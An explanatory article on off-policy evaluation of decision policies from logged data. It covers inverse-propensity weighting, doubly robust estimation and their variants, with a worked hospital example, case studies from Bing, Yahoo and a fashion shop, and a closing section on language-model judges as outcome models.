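# Off-policy evaluation of AI decision policies from logged data

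## What logged decisions can say about a new policy

Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made by a different rule. A hospital can use its treatment records to estimate how patients would have fared under a computer program's recommendations. A search engine can estimate how many clicks a new way of placing advertisements would have brought in. Testing a new rule directly takes time and money, and in medicine it exposes patients to a rule that may turn out worse than the old one. Off-policy evaluation is needed most when a trial would be dangerous, and the extreme case is an AI system that makes decisions no human has tried.

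In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a study of the advertising system behind Microsoft's Bing search engine, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) estimate that a typical live experiment takes a couple of months, and each one needs a complete working version of the proposed change. Evaluating changes from logs takes less time and work, and Natsubori and Ushiku (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, describe this use of logs as growing rapidly in real systems. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) uses four sets of recorded answers to derive rules for choosing which questions to give students, without experimenting on the students. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses logs of finished A/B tests, which assign fixed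 options at random, to decide whether a more elaborate adaptive experiment is worth running.

### Policies and their value

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The *context* is the information recorded about a situation before anyone acts, such as a patient's chart, or a search query and the time of day. Some policies always choose the same action in a given context, giving it probability 1. Human decision-makers have policies too, even if nobody wrote them down. If the doctors on a ward give a drug to 30% of the patients whose charts look a certain way, their policy assigns the drug probability 0.3 in that context.

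The *logging policy* is the one that made the recorded decisions, and the *target policy* is the new one under evaluation. Many papers call these the "behaviour policy" and the "evaluation policy".

The *value* of a policy is the average outcome that would follow if it made all the decisions. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, define it as an expectation taken in three stages: draw a context, let the policy draw an action, then draw the outcome. For a finite list of contexts and actions this becomes

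V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a)

Here p(x) is the share of cases with context x, π(a | x) is the probability that policy π takes action a in that context, and r(x, a) is the average outcome if every case with context x received action a. The evaluator knows π, the policy being evaluated, and can find p(x) by counting cases in the log. Estimating r(x, a) is harder because the log contains outcomes only for the actions that the logging policy took.

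The formula applies to problems with one decision per case, which computer scientists call *contextual bandits*. A doctor who adjusts a dose every few hours faces a harder problem, because each decision changes the context of the next.

### One outcome seen, the others missing

Statisticians describe this difficulty precisely using *potential outcomes*. If a patient can receive treatment A or treatment B, Y(A) is what would happen to that patient under A, and Y(B) is what would happen under B. Both are properties of the patient, fixed before anyone chooses a treatment. After the choice, we can observe only the outcome of the chosen treatment and can never learn the other.

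Evaluating decisions differs from evaluating predictions because a log records only the outcome of the decision that was made. To test a new image classifier, an engineer can run it on labelled photographs and count the mistakes, since the correct labels don't depend on the classifier's answers. Bottou and colleagues call this replaying the data. An engineer can't replay medical records this way. If the doctor chose treatment A and the new policy would have chosen treatment B, the record doesn't show what B would have done.

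In *Causal Inference*, a textbook on epidemiological methods, Hernán and Robins (2024) use an imaginary table of twenty Greek gods that lists whether each would die with a heart transplant and without one. Ten would die if all received transplants and ten if none did, so the transplant makes no difference on average, although it would kill six gods and save six others. A real study would record only one of the two outcomes for each god. In their example, thirteen gods receive a transplant and seven of them die, while three of the other seven die. The transplant looks harmful because the gods who received it were sicker to begin with.

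A log records each person's outcome under only one decision, which is sometimes enough to estimate average outcomes but generally not individual effects. Suppose treatment A succeeds for 90% of a group of patients and treatment B for 95%. B might cure an extra 5% and harm nobody, or it might cure the 10% whom A would fail and harm another 5% whom A would have cured. Both possibilities produce the same success rates, so neither logged data nor an ordinary randomised trial can distinguish them. A policy's value depends only on the averages, so it can be estimated, but it doesn't show which patients would be worse off if a hospital changed its rule.

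### A thousand patients

A hypothetical log covers 1,000 patients, 500 with a mild form of a disease and 500 with a severe form. The doctors preferred treatment B for sicker patients, so they gave it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Everyone else received treatment A. The outcome is 1 if the treatment succeeded and 0 if it failed.

| Context | Treatment | Patients | Successes | Success rate |
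|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Mild | B | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Severe | A | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Severe | B | 400 | 200 | 50% |

The counts match the true success rates exactly, to keep the arithmetic clean; a real log of this size would scatter around them.

An administrator who ignores severity sees that treatment A succeeded in 400 of its 500 patients (80%) and treatment B in 295 of its 500 (59%), so A appears better by 21 percentage points. But B has the higher success rate in both mild and severe cases, so both groups would do better on B.

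Half the patients are mild and half severe, so the policy "always A" has value 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65, and "always B" has value 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725. The doctors' own policy has value 0.695, because 695 of the 1,000 patients recovered under it. This figure needs no correction, since the log was produced by that same policy. Switching every patient to A based on the raw averages would lower the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, while switching every patient to B would raise it by 3.

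The misleading 59% is the correct value of "always B" for a population in which four-fifths of patients have severe cases, the same proportion as among those who received B. Likewise, 80% is what "always A" would achieve where four-fifths of cases are mild. A policy's value depends on the population, and the raw averages compare two policies on two different ones. For the same reason, a hospital whose intake later shifts towards severe cases cannot expect 0.725 from treatment B, even if the drug works as before.

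Bottou and colleagues describe a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases, and a less invasive procedure that reaches the stone through the skin succeeded in 83%. Yet surgery did better both among patients with small stones, by 93% to 87%, and among patients with large stones, by 73% to 69%. Doctors had sent most of the patients with small stones, who were easier to treat, to the less invasive procedure. Weighting each stone size by its share of all 700 patients gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the alternative, nearly the reverse of the raw rates. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

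### What has to hold

To get from 59% to 0.725, we applied the success rates of patients who received B to patients who received A. That step depends on assumptions about how the log was produced and how the new policy would affect the world. Collecting more records of the same kind is not enough to justify it.

*Overlap* requires that, in each context, the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. If the doctors had never given B to a mild patient, the 95% would be missing from the table, and the data could only place the value of "always B" within a range. Natsubori and Ushiku list new actions and logging policies that never vary their choice among the common situations that existing methods cannot handle.

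The second requirement is no *hidden confounding*, meaning that the logging policy must not have acted on anything unrecorded that also affects the outcome. If the doctors noticed which severe patients were frail, kept them off B and left frailty out of the chart, then the 50% describes sturdier patients than the ones who would newly receive the drug. No one can tell from the log alone whether this happened. Hernán and Robins say that this question cannot be answered in an observational study, and that the investigator must be willing to assume there is no hidden confounding.

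The outcome of one case must also not depend on the decisions made in others. A patient's recovery would depend on how other patients were treated if the disease were contagious or beds were short. Deploying the policy must not change the patients, the staff or the disease in ways that the old records could not show.

A smaller requirement is that "B" in the log must be the same treatment as the "B" that the new policy would order. If B is an operation and two exceptional surgeons performed the logged operations, then a nationwide program that prescribes B is ordering a different treatment under the same name.

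When these conditions hold, the probabilities that generated the log determine the target policy's value, which statisticians then call *identified*. The only uncertainty left in estimating it from a finite log is sampling error. If a condition fails, several values may fit the same records equally well.

Deliberately randomising decisions is the most reliable way to secure the conditions on the logging side. If the doctors in the example had tossed weighted coins, with a 20% chance of B for mild patients and 80% for severe ones, overlap would be certain and no hidden factor could have influenced their choices. Hernán and Robins call this a conditionally randomised experiment, and they describe analysing ordinary records as hoping that such an experiment happened to take place. Software can easily randomise decisions this way and record the probabilities. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy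 Evaluation* (2026) treats the choice of those probabilities as a design problem.

For five weeks, Bing multiplied its "mainline reserve", the score an advertisement must reach to appear in the prominent position, by a random number on each page. From 22 million logged pages, Bottou and colleagues estimated how a different reserve would have changed the number of advertisements shown, the clicks and the revenue. During the same weeks, Bing ran a separate slice of traffic with the reserve about 18% lower, and the measured results closely matched the estimates.

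It was a favourable test. The randomisation had already explored reserves well below that level, and the estimates became much more uncertain once the proposed reserve left the explored range. The engine also assigned each page view to a slice regardless of the user, so users who slowly tired of extra advertisements would have affected both slices alike. The researchers had limited their question to how the system would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They advised tracking other measures, such as human ratings of advertisement relevance, to notice when that assumption starts to fail.

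### Where the methods come from

Off-policy evaluation draws partly on survey sampling. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson published a general technique for samples whose members had unequal chances of selection. A log is such a sample, since the logging policy was more likely to choose some actions than others. Another source is the potential outcomes framework, which Jerzy Neyman applied to randomised experiments in 1923. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, recommended randomising whenever possible but considered carefully controlled nonrandomised data a reasonable and often necessary substitute. In 1986 James Robins, a physician who had wondered how best to adjust treatment as a patient's condition changes, extended the framework to treatments that vary over time, as Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) recount in *Causal Etiology of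 the Research of James M. Robins*. Researchers encountered the same problem separately in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, introduced importance sampling to the field, a classical technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. They knew of only one earlier method that properly used sequences of several decisions. Web advertising then supplied enormous logs and a commercial reason to use them. Bottou and colleagues worked from the theory of causal graphs. Dudík and colleagues combined Horvitz and Thompson's weighting idea with predictions of the outcome, and noted that medical statisticians studying treatment rules had been working on nearly the same problem.

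## Reweighting logged outcomes by importance sampling

The calculation for the hospital's "always B" policy averaged success rates within each severity group. This is easy with two groups, but a search engine may log millions of different contexts and see most of them only once, so there are no groups to average over. Importance sampling instead weights each logged outcome individually. An outcome gets more weight if the target policy would take the logged action more often than the logging policy did, and less weight if it would take it less often.

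Write μ(a | x) for the logging policy's probability of taking action a in context x. This is the action's *propensity*. The *importance weight* of a logged case divides the target policy's probability of the same action by the propensity:

w = π(a | x) / μ(a | x)

The *inverse-propensity estimator* multiplies each recorded outcome y by its weight and averages over all n cases in the log:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

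"Always B" gives treatment A probability 0, so the 500 patients who received A have weight 0 and drop out. A mild patient on B had a 20% chance of receiving it, so her weight is 1 / 0.2 = 5. In effect she stands in for herself and for four similar patients who received A. A severe patient on B has a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Treatment B succeeded for 95 mild patients and 200 severe ones, so the estimate is

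(95 × 5 + 200 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 0.725

This equals the true value. In a real log, chance would push the estimate up or down, but the estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many logs collected in the same way equals the true value. To prove this, take the average of weight times outcome for a single case:

E[w y] = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ μ(a | x) × [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × r(x, a)

= Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a)

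= V(π)

Most of the assumptions enter in the first line. It uses p(x), the distribution of contexts in the logged cases, so the new policy must be applied to the same population. It also uses r(x, a) for both the average outcome of logged cases with context x that received action a and the average outcome if every case with context x received a. These averages are equal only if there is no hidden confounding and no case's outcome depends on the actions taken in other cases.

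The step to the second line cancels μ(a | x), which is valid only if the weight uses the true propensity. It also requires overlap, because an action with zero propensity never appears in the log, so its term is missing from the sum. The proof doesn't assume a model of how outcomes depend on contexts, so an evaluator can apply the method without understanding the disease.

### Large weights and variance

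The variance for a single case is E[w²y²] − V(π)², and averaging over n independent cases divides it by n. Suppose the outcome is 0 or 1 and the target policy always takes the same action a in a given context. The variance of the estimate is then

(1/n) × [Σₓ p(x) r(x, a) / μ(a | x) − V(π)²]

The propensity is in the denominator, so rarely chosen actions dominate the sum. In the example, mild patients contribute 0.5 × 0.95 / 0.2 = 2.375 and severe patients 0.5 × 0.50 / 0.8 = 0.3125. The estimate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Giving B to all 1,000 patients would reduce that to 1.4 points, and a direct trial on 92 patients would be as precise as the reweighted log.

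Now suppose the doctors had given B to only 2% of mild patients. About ten would receive it, each with a weight of 50, and each success would add 5 percentage points to the estimate. The standard error would be 15 points. If there were sixteen successes by chance, the estimated success rate would be 105%. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) warns that propensities near zero can put the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth.

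Dudík and colleagues split the variance into parts due to differences between contexts, randomness in the outcomes, and the logging policy not always taking the target policy's action. The last part is 85% of the variance in the example. Suppose chance gave B to 120 mild patients instead of 100, and it succeeded for 114 of them, the usual 95%. The estimate would rise from 0.725 to 0.82, even though the drug works no better than before.

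Large weights also make the error bars less reliable. The usual confidence interval assumes that the average of many cases follows a bell curve. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which describes a large public log from the advertising company Criteo, concludes that this assumption probably fails for banners with four or more ad slots, where the largest inverse propensities are very big compared with the number of cases.

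### Effective sample size

A common summary of how unequal the weights are is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For "always B", the weights add up to 100 × 5 + 400 × 1.25 = 1,000 and their squares add up to 3,125, so the effective sample size is 320. The effective sample size always lies between 1, when one case has all the weight, and n, when all cases have equal weight (*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, 2020).

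The formula is a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace it to a 1992 derivation by Kong and argue that its many approximations make it hard to consider even a reasonable estimate. It also ignores the outcomes, as *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) notes, following the statistician Art Owen. In the hospital example, the inverse-propensity estimate is only as precise as one from 92 directly treated patients, well short of 320. The self-normalised estimate described below is as precise as one from about 460, because the largest weights belong to mild patients, whose outcomes vary little.

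Owen also recommends discarding an estimate whose effective sample size is below 1% of the log, and *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) includes this check in its evaluation procedure. The check catches only the worst cases. If 2% of mild patients receive B, the effective sample size is about 39 of 1,000, or 3.9%, so the estimate passes despite the 15-point standard error.

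### Accepting bias to reduce variance

*Self-normalising* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

V̂(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights. When chance gives B to 120 mild patients, the weights add up to 1,100, and the estimate is 820 / 1,100 = 0.745 instead of 0.82. The standard error in the example falls from 4.6 points to about 2.1. The estimate also stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, so a success rate can't exceed 100%. However, it is biased in small logs. If only one patient received B, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's outcome, whether or not the patient was typical. The bias shrinks as the log grows.

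*Clipping* replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. If outcomes are never negative, this can only lower the average estimate. Capping the weights at 3 in the example reduces the standard error to 3.0 points but lowers the estimate to 0.535. The added bias far outweighs the gain in precision because the clipped cases represent half the population. Clipping makes more sense when the extreme weights belong to a few unusual cases that contribute little to the policy's value.

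*Shrinkage* reduces the weights smoothly. One version, which Saito, Udagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, test alongside the other variants, replaces w with

λw / (w² + λ)

where λ is a positive number chosen by the evaluator. With λ = 100, a weight of 1.25 hardly changes, a weight of 5 becomes 4, and a weight of 50 falls to 1.9. A case with an extreme weight thus ends up counting for less than one with a moderate weight. A very large λ restores the original weights. The example's estimate would be 0.626 with λ = 100, so shrinkage is biased downwards here too. In practice, evaluators usually combine it with the doubly robust correction, which adds predictions of the outcome and is the subject of the next section.

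### Recording propensities

All these estimators need the propensities. Unless the system recorded them exactly, which Dudík and colleagues call "perfect logging", the analyst has to estimate them from the log, and errors in small propensities distort the result most. If the analyst puts the mild patients' chance of B at 25% instead of 20%, the estimate falls by 9.5 percentage points. Putting the severe patients' chance at 85% instead of 80% lowers the estimate by only 1.5 points.

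Leaving out a relevant part of the context can be worse. Half of all patients received B, so an analyst who ignores severity would give each of them a propensity of 0.5 and a weight of 2. The estimate becomes 295 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.59, the same as the misleading raw average. Analysts often check logged propensities by testing whether the weights average about 1, as they should if the propensities are right. Here they average exactly 1, so the check would not reveal the mistake.

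Estimated propensities can also give a more accurate estimate than the true ones when the analyst knows every relevant part of the context. In the log where chance gave B to 120 of 500 mild patients, using the observed share of 24% instead of the true 20% brings the estimate back from 0.82 to 0.725. This corrects for chance variation in how often each action was taken, much as self-normalising does, but it can't correct for relevant context that the analyst doesn't have.

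Systems often fail to record correct propensities even when they randomise. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's experience with a service that chose stories for the MSN home page. Editors sometimes locked a breaking story in place, overriding the program. Typical systems would log the editor's story with the probability of the story the program had chosen. Other processes updated users' browsing histories, so the stored context could differ from the one the program had used. Clicks also arrived at different speeds, which could make quickly clicked stories look better than they were.

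Their remedy is to record the context, action and propensity at the moment of decision, then wait a fixed time (ten minutes on MSN) before matching the outcome to the decision. The service picked a story at random 33% of the time. With 20 stories to choose from, each would have a propensity of at least 1.65%, which would keep the weights below about 61. Analysts can use such a log to evaluate many target policies, including ones devised after it was collected, whereas an ordinary A/B test needs live traffic for each policy.

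### Replay on Yahoo's front page

An early large test used a simpler procedure called *replay*. In 2009 Yahoo's front page highlighted one news story from a pool of about 20, and for a share of visitors it picked the story uniformly at random. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) went through this random log one visit at a time. If the program under evaluation would have shown the same story, they kept the visit and let the program learn from the result. Otherwise they skipped it.

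Replay averages the outcomes of the visits where the logged story matches the one the program would choose. If the log chose uniformly among K stories, this is the self-normalised estimator, because every matching visit has weight K, every other visit has weight 0, and K cancels. Replay can also evaluate a program that keeps learning, because the visits it keeps have the same distribution as live visits would. But it keeps only about one visit in K, so with 20 stories it discards about 95% of the data.

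The log covered about 40 million visits over ten days. Replayed click rates were very close to those of a policy that Yahoo was running live at the same time, both for individual stories and for daily totals. Live visitors kept seeing the same winning story and were probably growing less likely to click on it, so before comparing the rates, the researchers counted consecutive views of a story by one user as a single view.

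Li and colleagues then compared three learning programs, but unrecorded business rules had altered the live results. So for each program and day, they divided the replayed click rate by the live one and checked whether the ratios of different programs moved together. The fitted slopes were 1.02 for one pair of programs and 1.11 for the other, where 1 would mean both were distorted equally. They judged this good enough to compare programs reliably, but an 11% distortion is larger than the 4 or 5% gaps between the three algorithms in their separate test of how stable the estimates were.

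### Tests against a known answer

To test an estimator fairly, two policies should run side by side, so that the log of one can predict the measured value of the other. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) contains logs from two such policies on ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest fashion shopping site. For seven days in November 2019, the site chose at random between the two policies when recommending clothes. One picked items uniformly at random, while the other used Thompson sampling, which favours items likely to attract clicks but keeps trying others. In the campaign covering all items, visitors clicked on 0.35% of the random recommendations and 0.50% of those made by Thompson sampling.

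The table shows how well several estimators recovered the random policy's click rate from the algorithm's log. Each figure is the root mean squared error over 200 resampled logs, divided by the true click rate.

| Estimator | All items, 10,000 cases | All items, 300,000 cases | Men's items, 10,000 cases | Men's items, 300,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity | 54% | 14% | 72% | 15% |
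| Self-normalised | 47% | 14% | 72% | 13% |
| Outcome model only | 23% | 29% | 60% | 15% |
| Doubly robust | 34% | 14% | 73% | 12% |
| Doubly robust with shrinkage | 22% | 9% | 73% | 9% |

The algorithm's click rate was 43% higher than the random policy's. With 10,000 recommendations, the inverse-propensity estimator's typical error was larger than that difference. With 300,000, it was about a third of the difference. A log of 10,000 recommendations is small for this comparison because it contains only about 50 clicks.

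Shrinkage did well with the larger log, but its accuracy depended on λ. The best λ for predicting the random policy was 1,000, while predicting the algorithm from the random log required at least 5,000. An automatic tuning method chose 10,000 both times, which made the error 32% larger than necessary in one of the two cases.

The ranking changed in the 2021 tests by Saito, Udagawa and colleagues, who varied the outcome models and predicted in both directions. With 300,000 cases from the all-items campaign, clipped weighting had the lowest mean squared error, and the shrunken doubly robust estimator's was 3.3 times as large. They also tested the estimators on an online shop's coupon campaign with 39,687 users and three policies. When the outcome was whether a user consumed any content, clipped weighting did worst, with 29 times the mean squared error of self-normalised weighting, which did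 best. The log was small, and some of the logging policies almost always made the same choice. An estimator's good result on one log is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on another.

Since it is hard to know which estimator to trust, Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, combines several. Estimators applied to the same log make partly different errors, and a suitable weighted average can cancel some of them. If v is the list of estimates, Σ the matrix of their variances and covariances, and **1** a column of ones, the combination with the lowest variance is

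V̂ = (**1**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ v) / (**1**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ **1**)

On the men's campaign, the combined estimate had a confidence interval that contained the true value and was 47% as wide as the best single estimator's. The single estimator would need more than four times as much data to match that width. Gains on the other campaigns were smaller. The method also relies on its inputs being nearly unbiased. In simulations with around a million cases, adding a biased outcome model with a very narrow interval made the combined estimate overconfident too.

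Another recent estimator deals with extreme outcomes as well as extreme weights. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replace the ordinary average with

V̂ = (1/λ) log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(λ wᵢ yᵢ)]

where λ is now a negative number. If a weighted outcome is enormous, its exponential is close to zero, so no single case can dominate. As λ approaches 0, the formula turns back into the inverse-propensity estimator. The variance is never higher than that estimator's, but the result tends to be too low.

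In simulations with 1,000 cases and occasional extremely large outcomes, its mean squared error was 0.67, compared with 24 for shrinkage and about 134 for both clipping and self-normalising. It underestimated a true value of about 5.9 by roughly a tenth. The test put clipping at a disadvantage, because capping the weights does not limit the outcomes themselves. A rival estimator that takes the logarithm of each weighted outcome separately had an error of 0.78. When outcomes are only 0 or 1, the potential improvement is smaller. With λ = −0.1, the hospital estimate would be 0.628. This is nearly 10 percentage points too low, an error about twice the standard error of the inverse-propensity estimator.

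Behnamnia and colleagues also used the estimator to train programs that classify handwritten characters, after adding random noise to the logged propensities. Under the heaviest noise, it produced the most accurate program of the seven methods they compared. But when the logging policy already classified 88.1% of characters correctly, the new program classified only 86.1% correctly, and the other six methods did worse.

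## Predicting outcomes and correcting the predictions

Importance sampling gives weight 0 to every patient whose treatment the target policy would not have chosen, and it ignores how predictable many outcomes are. An *outcome model* is a fitted prediction r̂(x, a) of the average outcome when a case with context x receives action a. A regression, for instance, can use patients on both treatments to learn how much severity matters. The *direct method* predicts what would happen to every case in the log under the target policy and averages the predictions:

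V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a)

For "always B", the inner sum is the model's prediction for treatment B. A model that includes severity predicts 0.95 for the 500 mild patients and 0.50 for the 500 severe ones, and these predictions average to the true value of 0.725. A model that ignores severity predicts 0.59 for everyone, which is the raw average success rate of the patients who received B, so the direct method returns that same misleading figure.

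The direct method needs no propensities and has no large weights, so its estimates vary little from one log to the next. This stability can make a wrong estimate look reliable. The estimate of 0.59 comes from 500 patients and has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.63 and misses the true value. A larger log would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

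Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out that analysts usually fit the outcome model without regard to the target policy, so it may be accurate mainly for cases that have little effect on the estimate. Four-fifths of the patients who received B were severe cases, so the single prediction of 0.59 is 9 points off for severe patients but 36 points off for mild ones. Yet 400 of the 500 patients who would newly receive B are mild.

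### Doubly robust estimation

The log contains evidence of the model's mistakes. For each logged case, the *residual* is the actual outcome minus the predicted one. The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the direct method and adds the residuals, multiplied by their importance weights:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (yᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

Take the model that predicts 0.59 for everyone on B. It expects 59 successes among the 100 mild patients who received B, but there were 95, so their residuals add up to 36. It expects 236 successes among the 400 severe patients, but there were 200, so theirs add up to −36. Without weights the two sums would cancel. The mild patients have weight 5 and the severe ones 1.25, so the correction is

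(36 × 5 − 36 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 0.135

Adding this to 0.59 restores the true value of 0.725.

Plain importance sampling also gives 0.725, but the doubly robust estimate is more precise. Its standard error is 2.4 points with the bad outcome model and 1.8 with the correct one, compared with 4.6 for importance sampling. In the log where chance gave B to 120 mild patients instead of 100, importance sampling gives 0.82, while the doubly robust estimate, with predictions fixed in advance, is 0.761 with the bad model and 0.725 with the correct one.

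The doubly robust estimator can reduce the part of the variance that arises because the logging policy does not always take the target policy's action. In importance sampling, this part grows with the square of the average outcome, r(x, a)², whereas in the doubly robust estimator it grows with the square of the model's error. Even a crude model therefore helps if its errors are smaller than the outcomes, but a model with larger errors makes the estimate noisier than using no model.

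### When the models are wrong

The estimator is called "doubly robust" because a correct outcome model can make up for wrong propensities, and vice versa. Suppose the analyst uses the correct success rates of 0.95 and 0.50 but wrongly gives every patient a propensity of 0.5. Among patients on B, the residuals add up to zero in both the mild and severe groups. Their sum is still zero after each is multiplied by the wrong weight of 2, so the estimate stays at 0.725. Importance sampling with the same propensities gave 0.59.

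To find the bias in general, write μ̂(a | x) for the propensity the analyst uses and Δ(x, a) = r̂(x, a) − r(x, a) for the outcome model's error. Treat both models as fixed before the log is collected. In a given context, the logging policy takes action a with probability μ(a | x), and the average residual is then −Δ(x, a). The average doubly robust term is

Σₐ π(a | x) r̂(x, a) − Σₐ μ(a | x) × [π(a | x) / μ̂(a | x)] × Δ(x, a)

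Replacing r̂ with r + Δ and averaging over contexts gives

bias = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) × [1 − μ(a | x) / μ̂(a | x)] × Δ(x, a)

The bracket is the relative error in the propensity. Each term of the bias is the product of this error and the outcome model's error, so the term is zero if either error is zero. The two models can be correct for different patients, so the bias is still zero if, for example, the outcome model is correct for severe patients and the propensities are correct for mild ones.

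In practice both models are usually somewhat wrong, but the product of their errors is often small. In 2014 Dudík and colleagues proved that the bias is at most the largest relative error in the propensities times the average size of the outcome model's error. If the propensities are within 10% and the predictions are off by 10 percentage points on average, the bias is at most 1 point. In the hospital example, if the analyst uses the bad outcome model and puts the mild patients' chance of B at 25% instead of 20%, the estimate is 0.689, or 3.6 points too low. Importance sampling with the same propensity error is 9.5 points too low, and the direct method with the same outcome model is 13.5 points too low.

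Large errors in the estimated propensities can cause the correction to make the estimate worse. If the analyst estimates the mild patients' chance of receiving B at 8%, their weight rises to 12.5 and the estimate becomes 0.995, twice as far from the truth as the uncorrected 0.59. Wherever the estimated propensity is less than half the true one, the correction replaces the model's error with a larger one in the opposite direction.

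Double robustness does not protect against hidden confounding, because a missing confounder can make both models wrong. If the charts omit severity, the outcome model predicts 0.59 for everyone and every patient on B has the same weight. The residuals then cancel, so the estimate stays at 0.59.

When people made the logged decisions, the analyst has to estimate the propensities. In *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy*, Lee and Paik (2024) first fit a model of the logging policy. They then choose the outcome model that minimizes the final estimate's variance in large samples, rather than the one that predicts outcomes best. The estimate converges to the true value if either model has the correct form.

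### Cross-fitting

The bias formula assumes that the outcome model was not fitted to the same outcomes that are used to correct its predictions. A flexible model can nearly memorise its training data. Its residuals on those cases are then near zero, so the correction almost disappears even if the model predicts badly for other patients.

Analysts can avoid this by fitting the model on half of the log and computing the estimate on the other half, but then each step has only half the data. *Cross-fitting* uses the whole log for both steps. The analyst divides the log into, say, five parts, sets one aside, and fits the outcome model on the other four, along with the propensity model if the propensities are unknown. These models supply the predictions and weights for the part set aside, which they were not fitted to. After repeating this for each part, the analyst averages the results over the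 whole log.

Cross-fitting allows the use of flexible machine-learning models whose errors shrink slowly as the log grows. With n logged cases, sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the usual confidence interval is reliable in large logs if the bias shrinks faster than that. Because the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, it is enough for each error to shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4). With 10,000 cases, 1/√n is one hundredth and 1/n^(1/4) is one tenth.

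### The 2011 experiments

Dudík and colleagues traced the formula to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman on estimating averages in finite populations, and applied it to evaluating decision policies. They tested it on nine public classification datasets with 214 to 20,000 examples. To imitate a log, they treated each possible label as an action, picked one at random for each example, and revealed only whether it was correct. They trained a classifier on half the data to serve as the target policy, and used the full labels on the other half to calculate its true error rate. They repeated the random logging 500 times.

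The outcome model was linear, and the direct method was off by 6 to 28 percentage points. The doubly robust estimator had a smaller typical error than importance sampling on seven datasets, tied on one and did slightly worse on another. The largest proportional improvement was in letter recognition, where the typical error fell 39%, from 4.9 points to 3.0. That task had 26 possible labels, so each matching case had a weight of 26. On the two smallest datasets, even the biased direct method beat importance sampling.

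The difference was larger when the estimates were used to train new classifiers. On handwritten digits, one training method produced a classifier with a 64% error rate when it used importance-sampling estimates, compared with 9% when it used doubly robust estimates.

A second test used records of visits to a web portal by about 3.9 million browser identifiers, which averaged 23.8 visits each. The doubly robust estimator recovered this average from deliberately biased samples with a typical error 13.6% lower than importance sampling's. The researchers knew the exact propensities in both tests, so the results show that predictions reduce variance, but not whether they can correct an estimate when the propensities are wrong.

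### AI judges as outcome models

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the context and the entire response as the action. Importance weights are hard to use here because a model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new model gives each token of a 200-token response a 5% higher probability than the old model did, the response has a weight of about 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 1/28,500. Many companies also don't reveal these probabilities.

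Evaluators can usually run the new language model and collect as many responses as they like, but they lack trusted grades, which may require expert time. A second language model, acting as a judge, can predict those grades and so serve as the outcome model. This works only when generating a response does no harm and the outcome of interest is a grade of the response itself, rather than a later result such as what happened to a patient after receiving medical advice.

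*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge with a small number of trusted grades. In the version that Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, describe, the estimated value is

average judge score for the new responses + average of (trusted grade − judge score) for the graded responses

This is the doubly robust formula with every weight set to 1. If the graded responses are a random sample from the new model, the second term removes the judge's average error. If they come from an older model, the estimate is biased by the difference between the judge's average errors on the two models. For example, if the judge overrates the old model by 2 points and the new one by 10, the estimate is 8 points too high.

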